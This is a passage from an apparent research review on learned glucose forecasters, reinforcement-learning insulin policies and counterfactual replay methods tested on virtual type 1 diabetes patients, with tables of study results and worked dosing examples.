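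Like Lee and colleagues, who changed one input at a time, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) used virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator in *From Prediction to Practice*, so they knew the true glucose curve for every dose. They trained seven forecasters on records in which a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller, chose the insulin. For 20 virtual adults held out of training, they then ran the simulator repeatedly from the same history, with the same meals but different insulin, and compared the forecasts with the true change in glucose.

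When the basal rate changed, six of the seven forecasters correctly predicted the direction of the effect on glucose four hours later in fewer than 10% of cases. The seventh could not respond to insulin because of its design, so its RMSE for the effect of a change, 52 mg/dL, is the typical size of the true effect. The six that used insulin did worse, with RMSEs between 87 and 141 mg/dL.

A likely cause is the confounding described earlier. In the Control-IQ records, higher basal delivery correlated with higher glucose later (0.45). When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93.

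The forecasters did better with boluses. A linear model did best, predicting the right direction in 85.7% of cases. The researchers then had each model choose among 14 boluses by forecasting the glucose risk over the next four hours. The linear model picked the best dose in only 6.25% of episodes, about as often as a random choice would (1 in 14, or 7%). A neural network that predicted the right direction less often, in 73.4% of cases, picked the best dose in 31.25% of episodes. Using the same choice for every patient was right in 47.5%, although the researchers selected that choice after seeing the test results.

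Like Yamagata and colleagues' planner, the true ranking of the doses counts only the first four hours, so it may favour doses that cause low blood glucose later. A model that doesn't pick the top-ranked dose may therefore still have picked the safest one.

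## Closed-loop experiments on virtual patients

Researchers can find the true result of any insulin dose in a virtual patient, so they can measure a learned model's forecast error even for doses that nobody would normally take. They can't do this with a real patient's record, which contains glucose measurements only for the doses the patient took. In a closed-loop experiment, the learned model also chooses the doses. Each dose changes the virtual patient's glucose, which becomes the model's next input, and researchers measure how well the chosen doses control glucose.

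### A more accurate forecaster and worse doses

Lee and colleagues used this design to test whether the usual accuracy score identifies the right forecaster. They simulated 10 virtual adults for 100 days each under the mealtime formula, and used 70 days for training, 15 for choosing settings and 15 for testing. To imitate human error, they added an error of up to 20% to each carbohydrate count and shifted each bolus to as much as 15 minutes before or after the meal.

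The researchers compared an LSTM, trained separately for each adult, with the forecaster from Loop. They tried many versions of the LSTM with different network sizes and history lengths, and kept the one with the lowest four-hour RMSE on the days set aside for choosing settings. Loop's forecaster needs no training data because it adds up separate, fixed curves for the effects of carbohydrate and insulin.

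The network was more accurate on the held-out days. Its RMSE at 30 minutes was 11.57 mg/dL, compared with 18.46 for Loop, and the gap widened at longer horizons. A developer following standard practice would have chosen the network.

The researchers then connected each forecaster to the planner described earlier, which uses four-hour forecasts to compare 50 random boluses at every meal. They used each combination to treat each adult for another 100 days. To compare the forecasts fairly, they used a shared set of candidate doses, half from each forecaster's runs.

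| | Neural network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 min, held-out days | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| RMSE at 30 min, candidate doses | 20.69 | 23.98 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidate doses | 54.06 | 49.91 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, familiar doses only | 22.73 | 48.69 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, unfamiliar doses only | 62.83 | 50.40 |
| Median time in range | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Median time below range | 4.34% | 2.56% |
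| Median time above range | 17.42% | 10.07% |

A familiar dose is one that the formula could have produced for that meal. The network's four-hour error was less than half of Loop's for familiar doses but almost tripled for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's hardly changed. The network's overall error of 54.06 implies that about 70% of the candidates were unfamiliar, since 0.7 × 62.83² + 0.3 × 22.73² is close to 54.06². The planner therefore relied mostly on forecasts for unfamiliar doses, which the accuracy test had not covered.

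At 30 minutes, the network still did better on the planner's candidates, probably because insulin has had little effect by then. Testing unfamiliar doses only at a short horizon would have missed the reversal.

With the network, the median adult spent about 62 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, compared with 37 minutes with Loop. Time above range was also higher, so the network's mistakes led to both too much and too little insulin. The worst-affected quarter of adults spent at least 10.09% of the time below range with the network and at least 5.90% with Loop.

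To find the cause, the researchers simulated an average meal without insulin and an average bolus without a meal. Loop's forecasts were close to the true curves in both cases. The network had learned only the combined effect of meals and insulin, so it underestimated the rise after the meal and predicted that glucose would rise after the insulin.

### How much of the shortfall came from the forecasts

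Bad control can also come from a bad planner. Lee and colleagues checked this in an earlier version of the study, a January 2023 preprint, by giving the planner perfect forecasts from the simulator. The planner then kept glucose in range for a median of 92.83% of the time and below range for 0.69%, so it was capable of good control.

With a neural forecaster, the same planner kept virtual patients' glucose in range only 24.35% of the time and below range 73.91% of the time. With Loop, glucose was in range 34.20% of the time and above range for almost all the rest. The network was again more accurate, with a 30-minute RMSE of 15.24 mg/dL compared with 19.50 for Loop. It was also more accurate on real data from OhioT1DM, at 22.03 compared with 60.32. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that led to much more hypoglycaemia.

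The preprint also shows that a simple change to the accuracy test may not be enough. The researchers recalculated the RMSE using only moments when the recent record contained either insulin or food, but not both. The network still beat Loop in most of these comparisons, even though its forecasts after insulin alone looked like those for insulin and a meal together.

The improvement from 24% to 77% cannot be attributed to any one change, because the two versions differ in several ways. In the preprint, the network predicted one step at a time and the planner could give a bolus every five minutes. In the published study, the network predicted all four hours at once and the planner could act only at meals.

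Lee and colleagues note that the published experiment tested only mealtime doses, with one planner, on 10 virtual adults. They expect neural networks to do better eventually if they learn the separate effects of insulin and food, and they don't claim that rule-based forecasters are better in general. Loop may also have had an advantage that it would lack in real life. Its forecasts depend on settings that users enter themselves, and in the preprint the researchers checked those settings by comparing Loop's predictions with the simulator's, which can't be done for a real patient.

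The researchers also suggest that the problem may be milder in records from automatic controllers, where insulin follows carbohydrate less closely. Namazi and Shakeri's results give little support to this idea, because their forecasters were trained on such records and still mispredicted the effects of basal changes.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner that searches for the best predicted result tends to find the doses that the model overrates. One remedy is to fit several models, called an ensemble, and treat a dose with suspicion if their forecasts differ. Models fitted to the same record usually agree about familiar doses and differ more about the rest. A planner can use a penalised objective such as

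penalised risk = risk of the average forecast + λ × disagreement

where disagreement is the standard deviation of the forecasts and λ sets how heavily it counts. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the same by subtracting the penalty from the predicted reward at each simulated step:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

In this worked example, five networks each forecast a patient's glucose a few hours after a meal, for a usual dose of 6 units and an unusual dose of 9. In the version Yamagata and colleagues used, the risk of a glucose level G is 15.09 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)², which is zero at about 112 mg/dL.

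| Dose | Five forecasts, mg/dL | Average | Disagreement | Risk of the average | Penalised risk, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 135, 138, 140, 142, 145 | 140 | 3.4 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 9 units | 60, 90, 115, 140, 170 | 115 | 38.2 | 0.01 | 1.92 |

Without a penalty, the planner would give 9 units, because an average forecast of 115 looks almost ideal. With λ at 0.05, it gives 6. With λ at 0.02, the penalised risks are 1.17 for 6 units and 0.78 for 9, so it gives 9. The dose therefore depends on λ, and we can't determine the right λ from the patient's record, because the record doesn't contain the result of taking 9 units. If λ is very large, the planner only gives doses that resemble the recorded ones, which would be a problem during an illness, when the right dose may be unusual.

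Yamagata and colleagues calculated the risk of each network's forecast and then averaged the risks, which avoids having to set λ. In the example, the average risk is 1.11 for 6 units and 3.04 for 9 units. The risk for 9 units is higher mostly because one of its five forecasts is a glucose of 60 mg/dL. They define the risk margin as the average risk minus the risk of the average forecast. The margin is positive wherever the risk curve bends upwards. Although they describe the whole curve as bending upwards, their formula bends downwards above about 310 mg/dL, so at very high glucose levels the method slightly favours doses on which the networks disagree.

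Neither method can detect a mistake that all the networks share. If all five predicted glucose between 113 and 117 after the larger dose of 9 units, the planner would give that dose, even if it would actually lower glucose to 60.

### An ensemble in a closed loop

Yamagata and colleagues' ensemble consisted of five echo state networks, whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. Each network had its own random connections, which encourages the forecasts to differ where data are scarce. The planner started with untrained networks and chose the doses itself as it learned over 200 simulated days. If a forecast was too optimistic, the virtual patient's next readings corrected it. A model fitted to an existing record gets no such correction, and collecting it from real patients would be unsafe.

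For one virtual adult, the planner got through whole days without extreme glucose levels earlier in training with averaged risks than with averaged forecasts. By the end of training there was little difference. Time in range with and without risk averaging was 59.6% and 57.5% for a child, 100.0% and 95.9% for an adolescent, and 56.8% and 56.7% for the adult. These three were among the patients the planner treated most successfully, so the comparison gives no evidence about the patients for whom it failed.

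An ensemble can't detect the cause of those failures, the early-morning lows mentioned earlier, because all five forecasts ended before the lows began.

Across all nine virtual patients, the planner completed an average of 76% of test days without glucose falling below 20 or rising above 600 mg/dL. The ordinary mealtime formula completed 82%, and a deep Q-network, which learned without a model of glucose, completed 48%. The researchers describe their planner as similar to the formula or slightly better, partly because of its time in range. But they calculated time in range from completed days only, which left out the planner's worst results.

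### Short rollouts

Another way to limit a model's errors is to simulate only a short time ahead and start each rollout from a state that the patient has really been in. Errors then have fewer steps in which to build up, and the policy has less opportunity to reach states where the model is badly wrong. The drawback for diabetes is that a 30-minute rollout ends before most of the insulin's effect. Developers usually make up for this by adding an estimate of everything that comes later:

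score = sum of the rewards during the rollout + estimated value of its last state

A separate network supplies the value estimate, and the developers can train it on the patient's actual outcomes instead of the model's predictions.

In *G2P2C*, Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues (2024) added this kind of planning to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a separate policy for each of 20 virtual patients, 10 adults and 10 adolescents. Each policy chose all of its patient's insulin without information about meals, and trained on 800,000 five-minute steps, or about seven and a half years of simulated life. They used the same data to train a network to predict the next glucose reading.

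Once this network's RMSE fell below 15 mg/dL, the program began using it for planning. From each stored state, it simulated several 30-minute futures with different doses, chose the one with the highest score, and adjusted the policy to make that future's first dose more likely. The researchers then tested each policy on 1,500 simulated days and counted a catastrophic failure whenever glucose fell below 39 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

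| | Adults: time in range | Adults: days with a failure | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: days with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the learned model | 69.12% | 2.79% | 63.72% | 4.93% |
| G2P2C | 72.69% | 1.62% | 64.33% | 1.48% |
| Mealtime formula, exact carbohydrate counts | 71.02% | 0.39% | 71.43% | 0.00% |

Failures were less frequent with the learned model in both groups. Hettiarachchi and colleagues also saw less variation between test runs after planning began, which suggests that planning was partly responsible. But learning to predict glucose may also have improved the policy directly, because the glucose model and the policy shared part of a network, and the comparison with PPO doesn't separate these effects. A failure rate of 1.62% per day would still mean about six life-threatening events a year for one adult. The formula had far fewer failures, but it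 had advance information about every meal.

The accuracy threshold offers little protection against a model that ignores insulin. In the Manchester data, repeating the last reading as the prediction gave an RMSE of 6.6 mg/dL at five minutes, so such a model might pass a limit of 15 mg/dL. The simulated sensor may be noisier than the real ones, but the threshold still does not test the model's response to an insulin dose. Hettiarachchi and colleagues did not analyse how errors in the learned model affected glucose control.

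Their model also had better data than a patient's record would provide. The policy tried varied doses throughout its training and had no meal information, so no formula tied insulin to carbohydrate. The experiment is evidence that a learned model can help when the algorithm can keep experimenting on the patient, but it doesn't show that a model fitted to ordinary records would help.

### Staying close to recorded doses

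Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record, without trying any doses during training. Many of its algorithms estimate the future reward from each dose directly from the record, without a simulator, and choose doses with high estimates. These estimates can be far too high for doses missing from the record. A planner with a learned simulator has much the same problem, so these algorithms need similar protection.

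The protection can be a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded doses. The algorithm TD3-BC, in simplified form, trains the policy to maximise

estimated future reward of the policy's dose − w × (policy's dose − recorded dose)²

where w sets the strength of the pull. Wang and colleagues used a term with the same purpose when they trained a policy on a learned simulator. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) instead considers only doses similar to those in the record, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimates for doses outside it.

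Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, tested all three on 30 virtual patients. They generated 208 days of data per patient with a PID controller, a standard type that sets insulin according to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. The new policies took over the basal insulin, while a formula continued to set the mealtime boluses. For comparison, they also trained a version of Fox and colleagues' algorithm, which learns by trying doses on the virtual patient.

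| Method | Time in range | Time below range | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Learning by trial and error | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC added almost an hour a day in range without more hypoglycaemia. Emerson and colleagues point out that part of this gain may come from the estimate of active carbohydrate, which the policy received and the PID controller didn't. BCQ gained as much time in range but more than doubled the time below it. CQL had the fewest lows but did worse than the controller whose record it learned from. An algorithm therefore has to be cautious enough to prevent overdoses without being too cautious to improve on existing treatment, and the three algorithms differed greatly in how well they did this on the same data.

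The researchers kept the algorithms' published settings because tuning them would have required testing many policies on the patient. The same restriction would apply to real patients, which makes the result more relevant to them.

A policy that stays close to the record also depends on how good the recorded treatment was. When Emerson and colleagues generated the data with the 20th-best PID settings instead of the best, TD3-BC raised time in range by 3.9 percentage points over that controller and cut time below range by 4.7 points. But this policy had 13.2 points less time in range, and 8.1 points more time below it, than the policy trained on the best controller's record. About 100 days of data were enough to match or beat the controller, but 21 days were not.

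These records were more informative than most patients' records because the researchers had added random variation to the basal insulin and a 10% error to the carbohydrate estimates. They did this to expose the algorithms to a wider range of doses.

Training a policy on an imperfect simulator may work better than training it without one. Emerson and colleagues describe a doctoral thesis by Fox that compared offline learning with training on an inaccurate simulator of one virtual adult. The offline policies were competent, but the policy trained on the inaccurate simulator did better. One adult is too few to settle the question, and the result depends on what was wrong with the simulator. A simulator with slightly wrong parameters, but in which insulin acts in the right direction, is much better for training than the neural forecaster that Lee and colleagues tested.

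### Hard limits on the dose

A dose limit doesn't depend on the model, so it works even if every forecast is wrong. Lee and colleagues' planner could not give more insulin than a meal with 40% of the day's carbohydrate would need. The virtual adults ate three meals of similar size, so the limit was only about a fifth above the dose for an average meal. This may largely explain why the planner still kept patients in range 77% of the time, even though its network predicted that glucose would rise after insulin.

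A fixed limit gives less protection at small meals. For an adult with the average Manchester settings who usually eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, a limit 20% above the usual dose is 7.9 units. If they eat only 20 grams and the planner gives the maximum, the dose is 5.7 units too high, enough to lower glucose by about 180 mg/dL. A limit based on meal size and insulin on board, as in the planner of Cai and colleagues, would prevent this, but it requires an accurate carbohydrate count.

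Fox and colleagues limited the actions their policies could take. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1. An output of 1 delivers roughly a normal meal bolus for that patient, and any output below zero delivers no insulin, so half of the possible outputs cannot cause an overdose. When the researchers removed the negative half of the range for one virtual child, the share of ten-day test runs that ended in catastrophic failure rose from 0% to 6.6%. For four hard-to-control patients, removing the scaling to each patient raised the median risk by 13%.

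### Unstable policies and rare failures

Policies can also be dangerous when the simulator has no errors. Fox and colleagues trained and tested their policies on the same version of UVA/Padova, so the virtual patients responded the same way in testing as in training. Performance still rose and fell sharply during training, and a policy that controlled glucose well could become dangerous after a few more rounds.

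The method of choosing a policy therefore had an enormous effect. The researchers saved the policy after each of 300 rounds of training and tested each version on 10 new simulated days. They defined a catastrophic failure as glucose below 5 mg/dL, and compared three ways of choosing the version to use:

| Version chosen | Ten-day test runs with a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| The last one | almost half |
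| The one with the lowest average risk on the 10 days | nearly a fifth |
| The one with the lowest average risk, after rejecting any that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL | 0.07% |

A ten-day average can hide one night of fatally low glucose, which is why a separate check on the lowest glucose level helped so much. This may also explain much of the poor result for trial-and-error learning in the table from Emerson and colleagues. They deliberately used the final version of the policy, arguing that a device that keeps learning would always run its latest policy.

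Two changes to the training also reduced failures. The penalty for extreme glucose levels, described earlier, cut the failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2% in six patients. Varying the meals and sensor noise between training runs, instead of repeating the same ones, cut it from 2.05% to 0.15% in seven patients.

The remaining failures were easy to miss. One set of policies, which Fox and colleagues had first trained on another virtual patient and then adapted to each person, failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs. The first 450 of these runs, which cover more than 12 years, contained no failures. At a rate of 20 in 9,000, there is a 37% chance of finding no failures in 450 independent runs. The researchers also found only 5 failures when they tested the same policies for three days at a time.

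The same arithmetic applies to the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who tested each algorithm on 270 ten-day runs. A policy with the failure rate Fox and colleagues found would complete all 270 runs without a failure about 55% of the time. The zero failure counts Emerson and colleagues reported are evidence that failures are uncommon, but they don't rule out a rate that would be unacceptable in a device people wear for years.

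The transferred policies had no catastrophic failures before they were adapted to individual patients. The catastrophic failure rate rose to 0.5% after five rounds of training on the new patient, then fell to 0.22% by the end. Fox and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the policies too aggressive.

Checks like these have to use a different simulator from the learned one that the policy was trained on. If developers use the training simulator to choose among 300 versions of the policy, they may pick the version that benefits most from the simulator's errors. A simulator in which insulin barely lowers glucose will also rarely produce a reading below 30 mg/dL, however dangerous the doses are.

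### The virtual patient is also a model

In all of these experiments, the "true" result of a dose is the output of UVA/Padova's equations. The virtual patients don't fall ill, exercise or become stressed, and every meal follows a schedule the researchers wrote. Fox and colleagues add that the simulator may not capture how patients differ or how their bodies change over time, and that its population doesn't distinguish people by gender or ethnicity.

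If the insulin, food and starting state determine everything except sensor noise, virtual patients' records contain little of the confounding found in real records. A method that works on virtual patients may therefore fail on real ones. The failure that Lee and colleagues found is more likely to carry over to real patients, because it arose without that confounding and because real records in OhioT1DM have the same close link between insulin and carbohydrate.

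Some simplifications make the results look worse than they would be in real patients. The virtual patients of Fox and colleagues and Yamagata and colleagues never ate anything to treat low blood glucose, whereas most people who feel a low coming take sugar. Doing so would probably have averted many of the simulated catastrophic failures. The comparison between two methods is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute number of failures, provided that both methods cause lows that a patient would notice in time.

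A policy can also exploit errors in the mechanistic simulator. Fox and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on about 16 simulated years, which gave it many chances to find doses that work only in UVA/Padova. Those doses would count as successes in a test on the same simulator. Testing on a second simulator with different equations could expose some of them, but not those that rely on an error both simulators share.

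## Estimating from past records what a different treatment would have done

If a patient took 6 units of insulin with dinner last Tuesday, the record contains the glucose curve for 6 units but not for 5. Statisticians call the missing outcome a counterfactual. Vettoretti (2017), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision-making modeling for the in silico assessment*, points out that a direct check would need sensor data from the same patient, over the same hours, under two different treatments, which is possible only in simulation. Researchers can estimate the counterfactual by replay, which simulates the recorded day with a different dose, or by off-policy evaluation, which relies on occasions when patients happened to take the dose that a new policy would have chosen.

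### Replaying a recorded day

*ReplayBG* (Cappon, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2023) describes free software that fits a mechanistic digital twin to part of a patient's record and then simulates the same period with different insulin or food. Prendin and colleagues used the software to evaluate the correction doses their networks recommended.

The user first chooses a window, usually a single meal or a whole day. The *Choosing Blueprint* page of ReplayBG's manual recommends starting the window about four hours after the last meal or dose, because the model assumes the body begins in a steady state. For longer periods, the user fits a separate twin to each day and starts each one from the final state of the day before.

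The software then fits the model to the sensor readings, using the logged insulin and carbohydrate as inputs. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a central equation with the same form as the Roy-Parker equation described earlier, except that insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low. In the version Hoang and colleagues used, the software estimates eight parameters for each patient, including insulin sensitivity (how strongly insulin lowers glucose), resting glucose and the speeds of digestion and insulin absorption. The other parameters keep population values.

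Several combinations of parameters may fit the same day's readings, so the software keeps a sample of them rather than just one. It draws the sample using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that returns most often to combinations that fit the readings and are plausible for people with type 1 diabetes.

To replay the day, the user keeps these parameters, changes the insulin or food, and runs the model again. The *Replaying* page of the ReplayBG manual gives an example that multiplies every recorded bolus by 0.8. By default, the software runs the model with 1,000 of the saved parameter combinations and reports the median glucose curve with a band around it.

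Changing one dose would often have changed later decisions too. A patient whose glucose stayed lower after lunch would have needed a smaller correction at dinner. The software can recalculate boluses during the simulation and add correction doses or sugar for lows, using rules that the user supplies. But the rules for corrections and sugar are off by default. A replay that reuses the recorded food will also include any recorded sugar that the patient took for a low, even if the new dose would have prevented that low.

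### An unlogged snack in a replay

Replay assumes that the fitted parameters would have been the same under the new dose and that the log contains all the food. Unlogged food can distort the fitted effect of insulin. Suppose again that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 4. The patient's glucose is 240 when they take 3 units and eat a snack with 15 grams of carbohydrate, which they don't log. The insulin lowers glucose by 120 and the snack raises it by 60, so glucose ends at 180. Based on the log alone, each unit appears to have lowered glucose by only 20.

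The log shows 3 units of insulin, no food and a fall of 60 mg/dL. A twin fitted as if insulin caused the whole fall has an effect of 20 mg/dL per unit, half the true value, but it reproduces the recorded result exactly. If the user looks for the dose that would have brought glucose from 240 to 120 mg/dL, the replay gives 120 ÷ 20 = 6 units. Because the unlogged snack raised glucose by 60 mg/dL, 6 units that afternoon would really have left the patient at 240 + 60 − (6 × 40) = 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia. On a day without the snack, 6 units would be twice the right dose and could be fatal.

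The error in the replayed glucose on the recorded day is

(true insulin effect − fitted insulin effect) × change in dose

The prediction error is zero at the recorded dose, 6 mg/dL when the dose changes by 10% (0.3 units), and 60 mg/dL when the dose doubles. A good fit to the recorded day therefore does not reveal this error.

A real fit may distort insulin sensitivity less than this, because it can also account for the missing food with a higher resting glucose and it favours plausible values. Some models have other ways to handle errors in the log. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* (Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) estimates separately for each meal how much carbohydrate reached the blood and how fast. A miscounted meal can then change the estimate for that meal instead of the estimated insulin effect, but an unlogged snack has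 no entry to adjust.

Insulin sensitivity also changes with exercise, illness and the time of day. ReplayBG's manual lists exercise as an input that the software doesn't yet support. Deichmann and colleagues built exercise into their model using movement sensors and replayed recorded days from children with type 1 diabetes, changing the meals, insulin and activity. In the model, exercise raises insulin sensitivity, and the increase then fades with a time constant of 10 hours, so about 37% of it remains after 10 hours and 9% after a day. If a twin has one insulin sensitivity for a window that includes a football match, the fitted value is a compromise between the values before and after it. A replay that moves a dose from before the match to after it, or the reverse, will get the dose's effect wrong.

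Using a replayed dose on a later day also assumes that the patient's physiology will be similar then. Izzi (2026), in *Modeling the metabolic trajectory of patients with type 1 diabetes*, notes that current twins typically simulate each day independently and don't model how a patient changes between days.

### The best fit and the best prediction

Hoang and colleagues tested how well a simulator that fits one day of data predicts glucose under other conditions. They compared ReplayBG with a search for the single most probable set of parameters and with their own method, simulation-based inference. Their method draws 5,000 sets of parameters, simulates a glucose curve for each, and trains a neural network to estimate which parameters could have produced a given curve. It also estimates the state of the body at the start of the window, including insulin and food still active, instead of assuming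 a steady state.

The researchers simulated all the test data, generating 50 glucose curves, each with its own parameters, from the same simplified version of UVA/Padova that ReplayBG uses. They fitted each method to 22 hours of data, then compared its predictions with the true curve for the same period, for the next day, and for the same period with different meals. The table gives the average RMSE in mg/dL.

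| Method | Fitted period | Next day | Altered meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayBG | 8.31 | 20.76 | 17.83 |
| Single most probable fit | 17.30 | 23.81 | 21.97 |
| Simulation-based inference | 15.12 | 16.09 | 15.56 |

ReplayBG had by far the lowest error on the day it was fitted to, but its error was two and a half times as high the next day. Simulation-based inference fitted the first day less closely but did better than ReplayBG in both other tests. Its parameter estimates were also closer to the true values. For example, its average error in resting glucose was 5.0 mg/dL, compared with 19.1 mg/dL for ReplayBG.

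Hoang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ReplayBG's assumption that the patient starts at steady state. If insulin from an earlier dose is still active and the model starts without it, fitting the resulting fall in glucose distorts other parameters. The model then matches the fitted day better but is less accurate on the next. The simulated patients often started with food or insulin still active, which ReplayBG's manual advises against, so the comparison understates how well ReplayBG would perform with careful use.

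ReplayBG's 95% intervals were also overconfident, containing the true parameter value only 23% of the time, compared with 96.5% for simulation-based inference. The band around a replayed curve is computed from the same sample of parameters, so a narrow band may not mean the curve is accurate. Running the search for too few steps may have contributed to the overconfidence. Hoang and colleagues ran 5,000 main steps after a warm-up of 10,000, while ReplayBG's *Twinning Procedure* recommends at least 50,000 steps for real use.

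The new method also had an advantage because the test curves came from the same distribution of virtual patients as its training data. It was also trained on one fixed schedule of meals and insulin. Once trained, it takes about 3 seconds per patient, compared with 46 minutes for ReplayBG, but a patient with a different schedule would need a network trained on that schedule or on varied ones.

Even so, the ReplayBG results are a reason for caution with real data. The log was complete, the parameters didn't change overnight and the equations were exactly right, yet a close fit to one day was still a misleading guide to accuracy on the next. The study altered meals but doesn't report a test with altered insulin, and that test matters more for dosing.

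### How far a replayed dose can move from the recorded one

Vettoretti tested changes in insulin dosing using an older replay method, which Patek and colleagues published in 2016. This method fixes the insulin effect in advance, using a formula based on the patient's daily insulin dose. It then calculates an extra flow of glucose, called the net effect, that makes the model reproduce the sensor readings. The net effect is supposed to contain meals, exercise and everything else the model leaves out. A replay changes the insulin while keeping the net effect the same.

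This would solve the snack problem if the assumed insulin effect were right. With an assumed effect of 40 mg/dL per unit, the method would assign the missing 60 mg/dL to the net effect and correctly predict a glucose of 60 mg/dL after 6 units. With an assumed effect of 25 mg/dL per unit, it would assign only 15 mg/dL to the net effect and predict 105 mg/dL. Both assumptions reproduce the recorded afternoon equally well.

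Vettoretti applied the same changes to the replay and to virtual patients in UVA/Padova, and treated the simulator's output as the truth. When basal insulin was increased by 10% and 20%, the replay followed the true curve fairly closely, although it underestimated the day's time above 180 mg/dL by 1.0 and 1.9 hours. With a 50% increase, it overestimated the time below 70 mg/dL by 6.4 hours. Part of that error arose because the replay kept the original meal boluses, while the simulator recalculated them when glucose was lower, reducing the breakfast bolus, for example, from 3.1 to 1.2 units. Decreases in basal insulin were harder to replay, and at 20% the method already overestimated the time above 180 mg/dL by 4.3 hours.

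The most worrying result came from changing a bolus. One virtual patient had a low during the night after too much insulin at dinner. The replay predicted that a 30% smaller dose would have prevented it, but in the simulator the patient still spent 2.6 hours below 70 mg/dL with that dose, and only a cut of at least 50% prevented the low. The replay had overestimated the effect of removing insulin. This error is dangerous when reducing an excessive dose because the cut will be too small. In the earlier examples, underestimating insulin's effect was more dangerous because it led to overdoses.

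Vettoretti used one virtual patient for each type of change, so the results don't establish a general limit of 10% or 20%. The older method fixes 10 of its 13 parameters at population values and replaces the curved response to insulin with a straight-line approximation. ReplayBG estimates eight parameters from the patient's own data and keeps the curved response. Cappon and colleagues tested it on 100 virtual patients in five scenarios with altered insulin or carbohydrate, and found it highly accurate and significantly better than an existing method in almost all of them. But those patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, and ReplayBG uses a simplified version of its equations, so real patients are a harder test.

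### Reweighting what patients really did

Off-policy evaluation can work without a simulator. It estimates the value of a new policy from records made under the behaviour policy, giving more weight to records in which the patient acted as the new policy would have. The basic method, importance sampling, gives each record the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × …

with one factor for each dosing decision. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses the recorded dose a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy chose it. If R is the total reward in a record, the estimated value of the new policy over n records is

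(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a patient takes 6 units of insulin for 80% of meals and 7 units for the other 20%, at random, and we want to evaluate a policy that always gives 7. Each meal with 6 units gets a weight of zero, and each meal with 7 gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Out of 1,000 meals, about 200 have a nonzero weight, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of what happens after one meal.

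To evaluate a day with three meals, we need days on which the patient took 7 units at every meal. The chance of that is 0.2³ = 0.8%, so only about 8 of 1,000 days retain any weight, and each counts 125 times. If the new policy would cause a severe low on 1% of days, there is a 92% chance that none of those 8 days contains one, which would make the estimated risk zero. With 21 meals, only about one week in 477 trillion would match.

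A less extreme policy loses its data more slowly. If the new policy gives 7 units 60% of the time and 6 units otherwise, the weights for a single meal are 3 and 0.5, so every record counts for something. A common measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In this example, the effective sample size falls by about half with each meal. It is about 500 for a thousand records of single meals, and about 125 for a thousand records of days with three meals each. With a thousand week-long records, a handful would carry nearly all the weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records, n, makes the estimate more stable but can't restore the lost information.

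Insulin records are often worse than this. If a patient follows the mealtime formula exactly, none of their records match a policy that would give different doses. An automated pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and the weight is a product with one factor for each decision.

Confounding distorts these estimates too. If the patient takes 7 units only before an unlogged dessert, the reweighted records will show high glucose after 7 units.

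The same problems arose in a debate over treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2018, researchers published the AI Clinician, a policy trained on intensive-care records to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Its developers reweighted the records and estimated that it would do better than the doctors. Critics objected that few patients had received the recommended treatment throughout, so the estimate relied on a small part of the data. They also argued that doctors treat sicker patients differently for reasons the records don't fully capture.

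Researchers can also combine reweighting with a simulator. For a single decision, the combined estimate is the simulated reward of the new policy plus the average of

w × (recorded reward − simulated reward for the recorded dose)

The second part corrects the simulator wherever the records overlap with the new policy. For a dose that nobody took, it makes no correction, so the estimate depends entirely on the simulator.

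### Which counterfactual quantities data can test

Reweighting estimates an average over many records, while replay estimates what would have happened to one person on one day. Laudy (2026) argues in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* that this difference determines which results data can ever confirm.

Some quantities, such as average glucose or the share of nights with a low, depend on the outcomes under each treatment separately. We can in principle test these by giving some people one dose and some the other. Other quantities depend on both outcomes for the same person at the same time, which nobody can observe. Suppose that lows occur on 5% of nights with the usual dose and 5% with a new dose. The lows might occur on exactly the same nights, or the new dose might prevent all the original lows and cause as many on other nights. A trial that compares the two rates can't distinguish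 these possibilities.

Laudy illustrates this with two simulators that agree on the results of each treatment, so every comparison with observed outcomes comes out the same for both. In both, a treatment raises the average score from 5 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. In the first simulator, a person's scores with and without the treatment have a correlation of 0.9, and 87% of people benefit. In the second, the correlation is −0.5, and 61% benefit while 39% are harmed.

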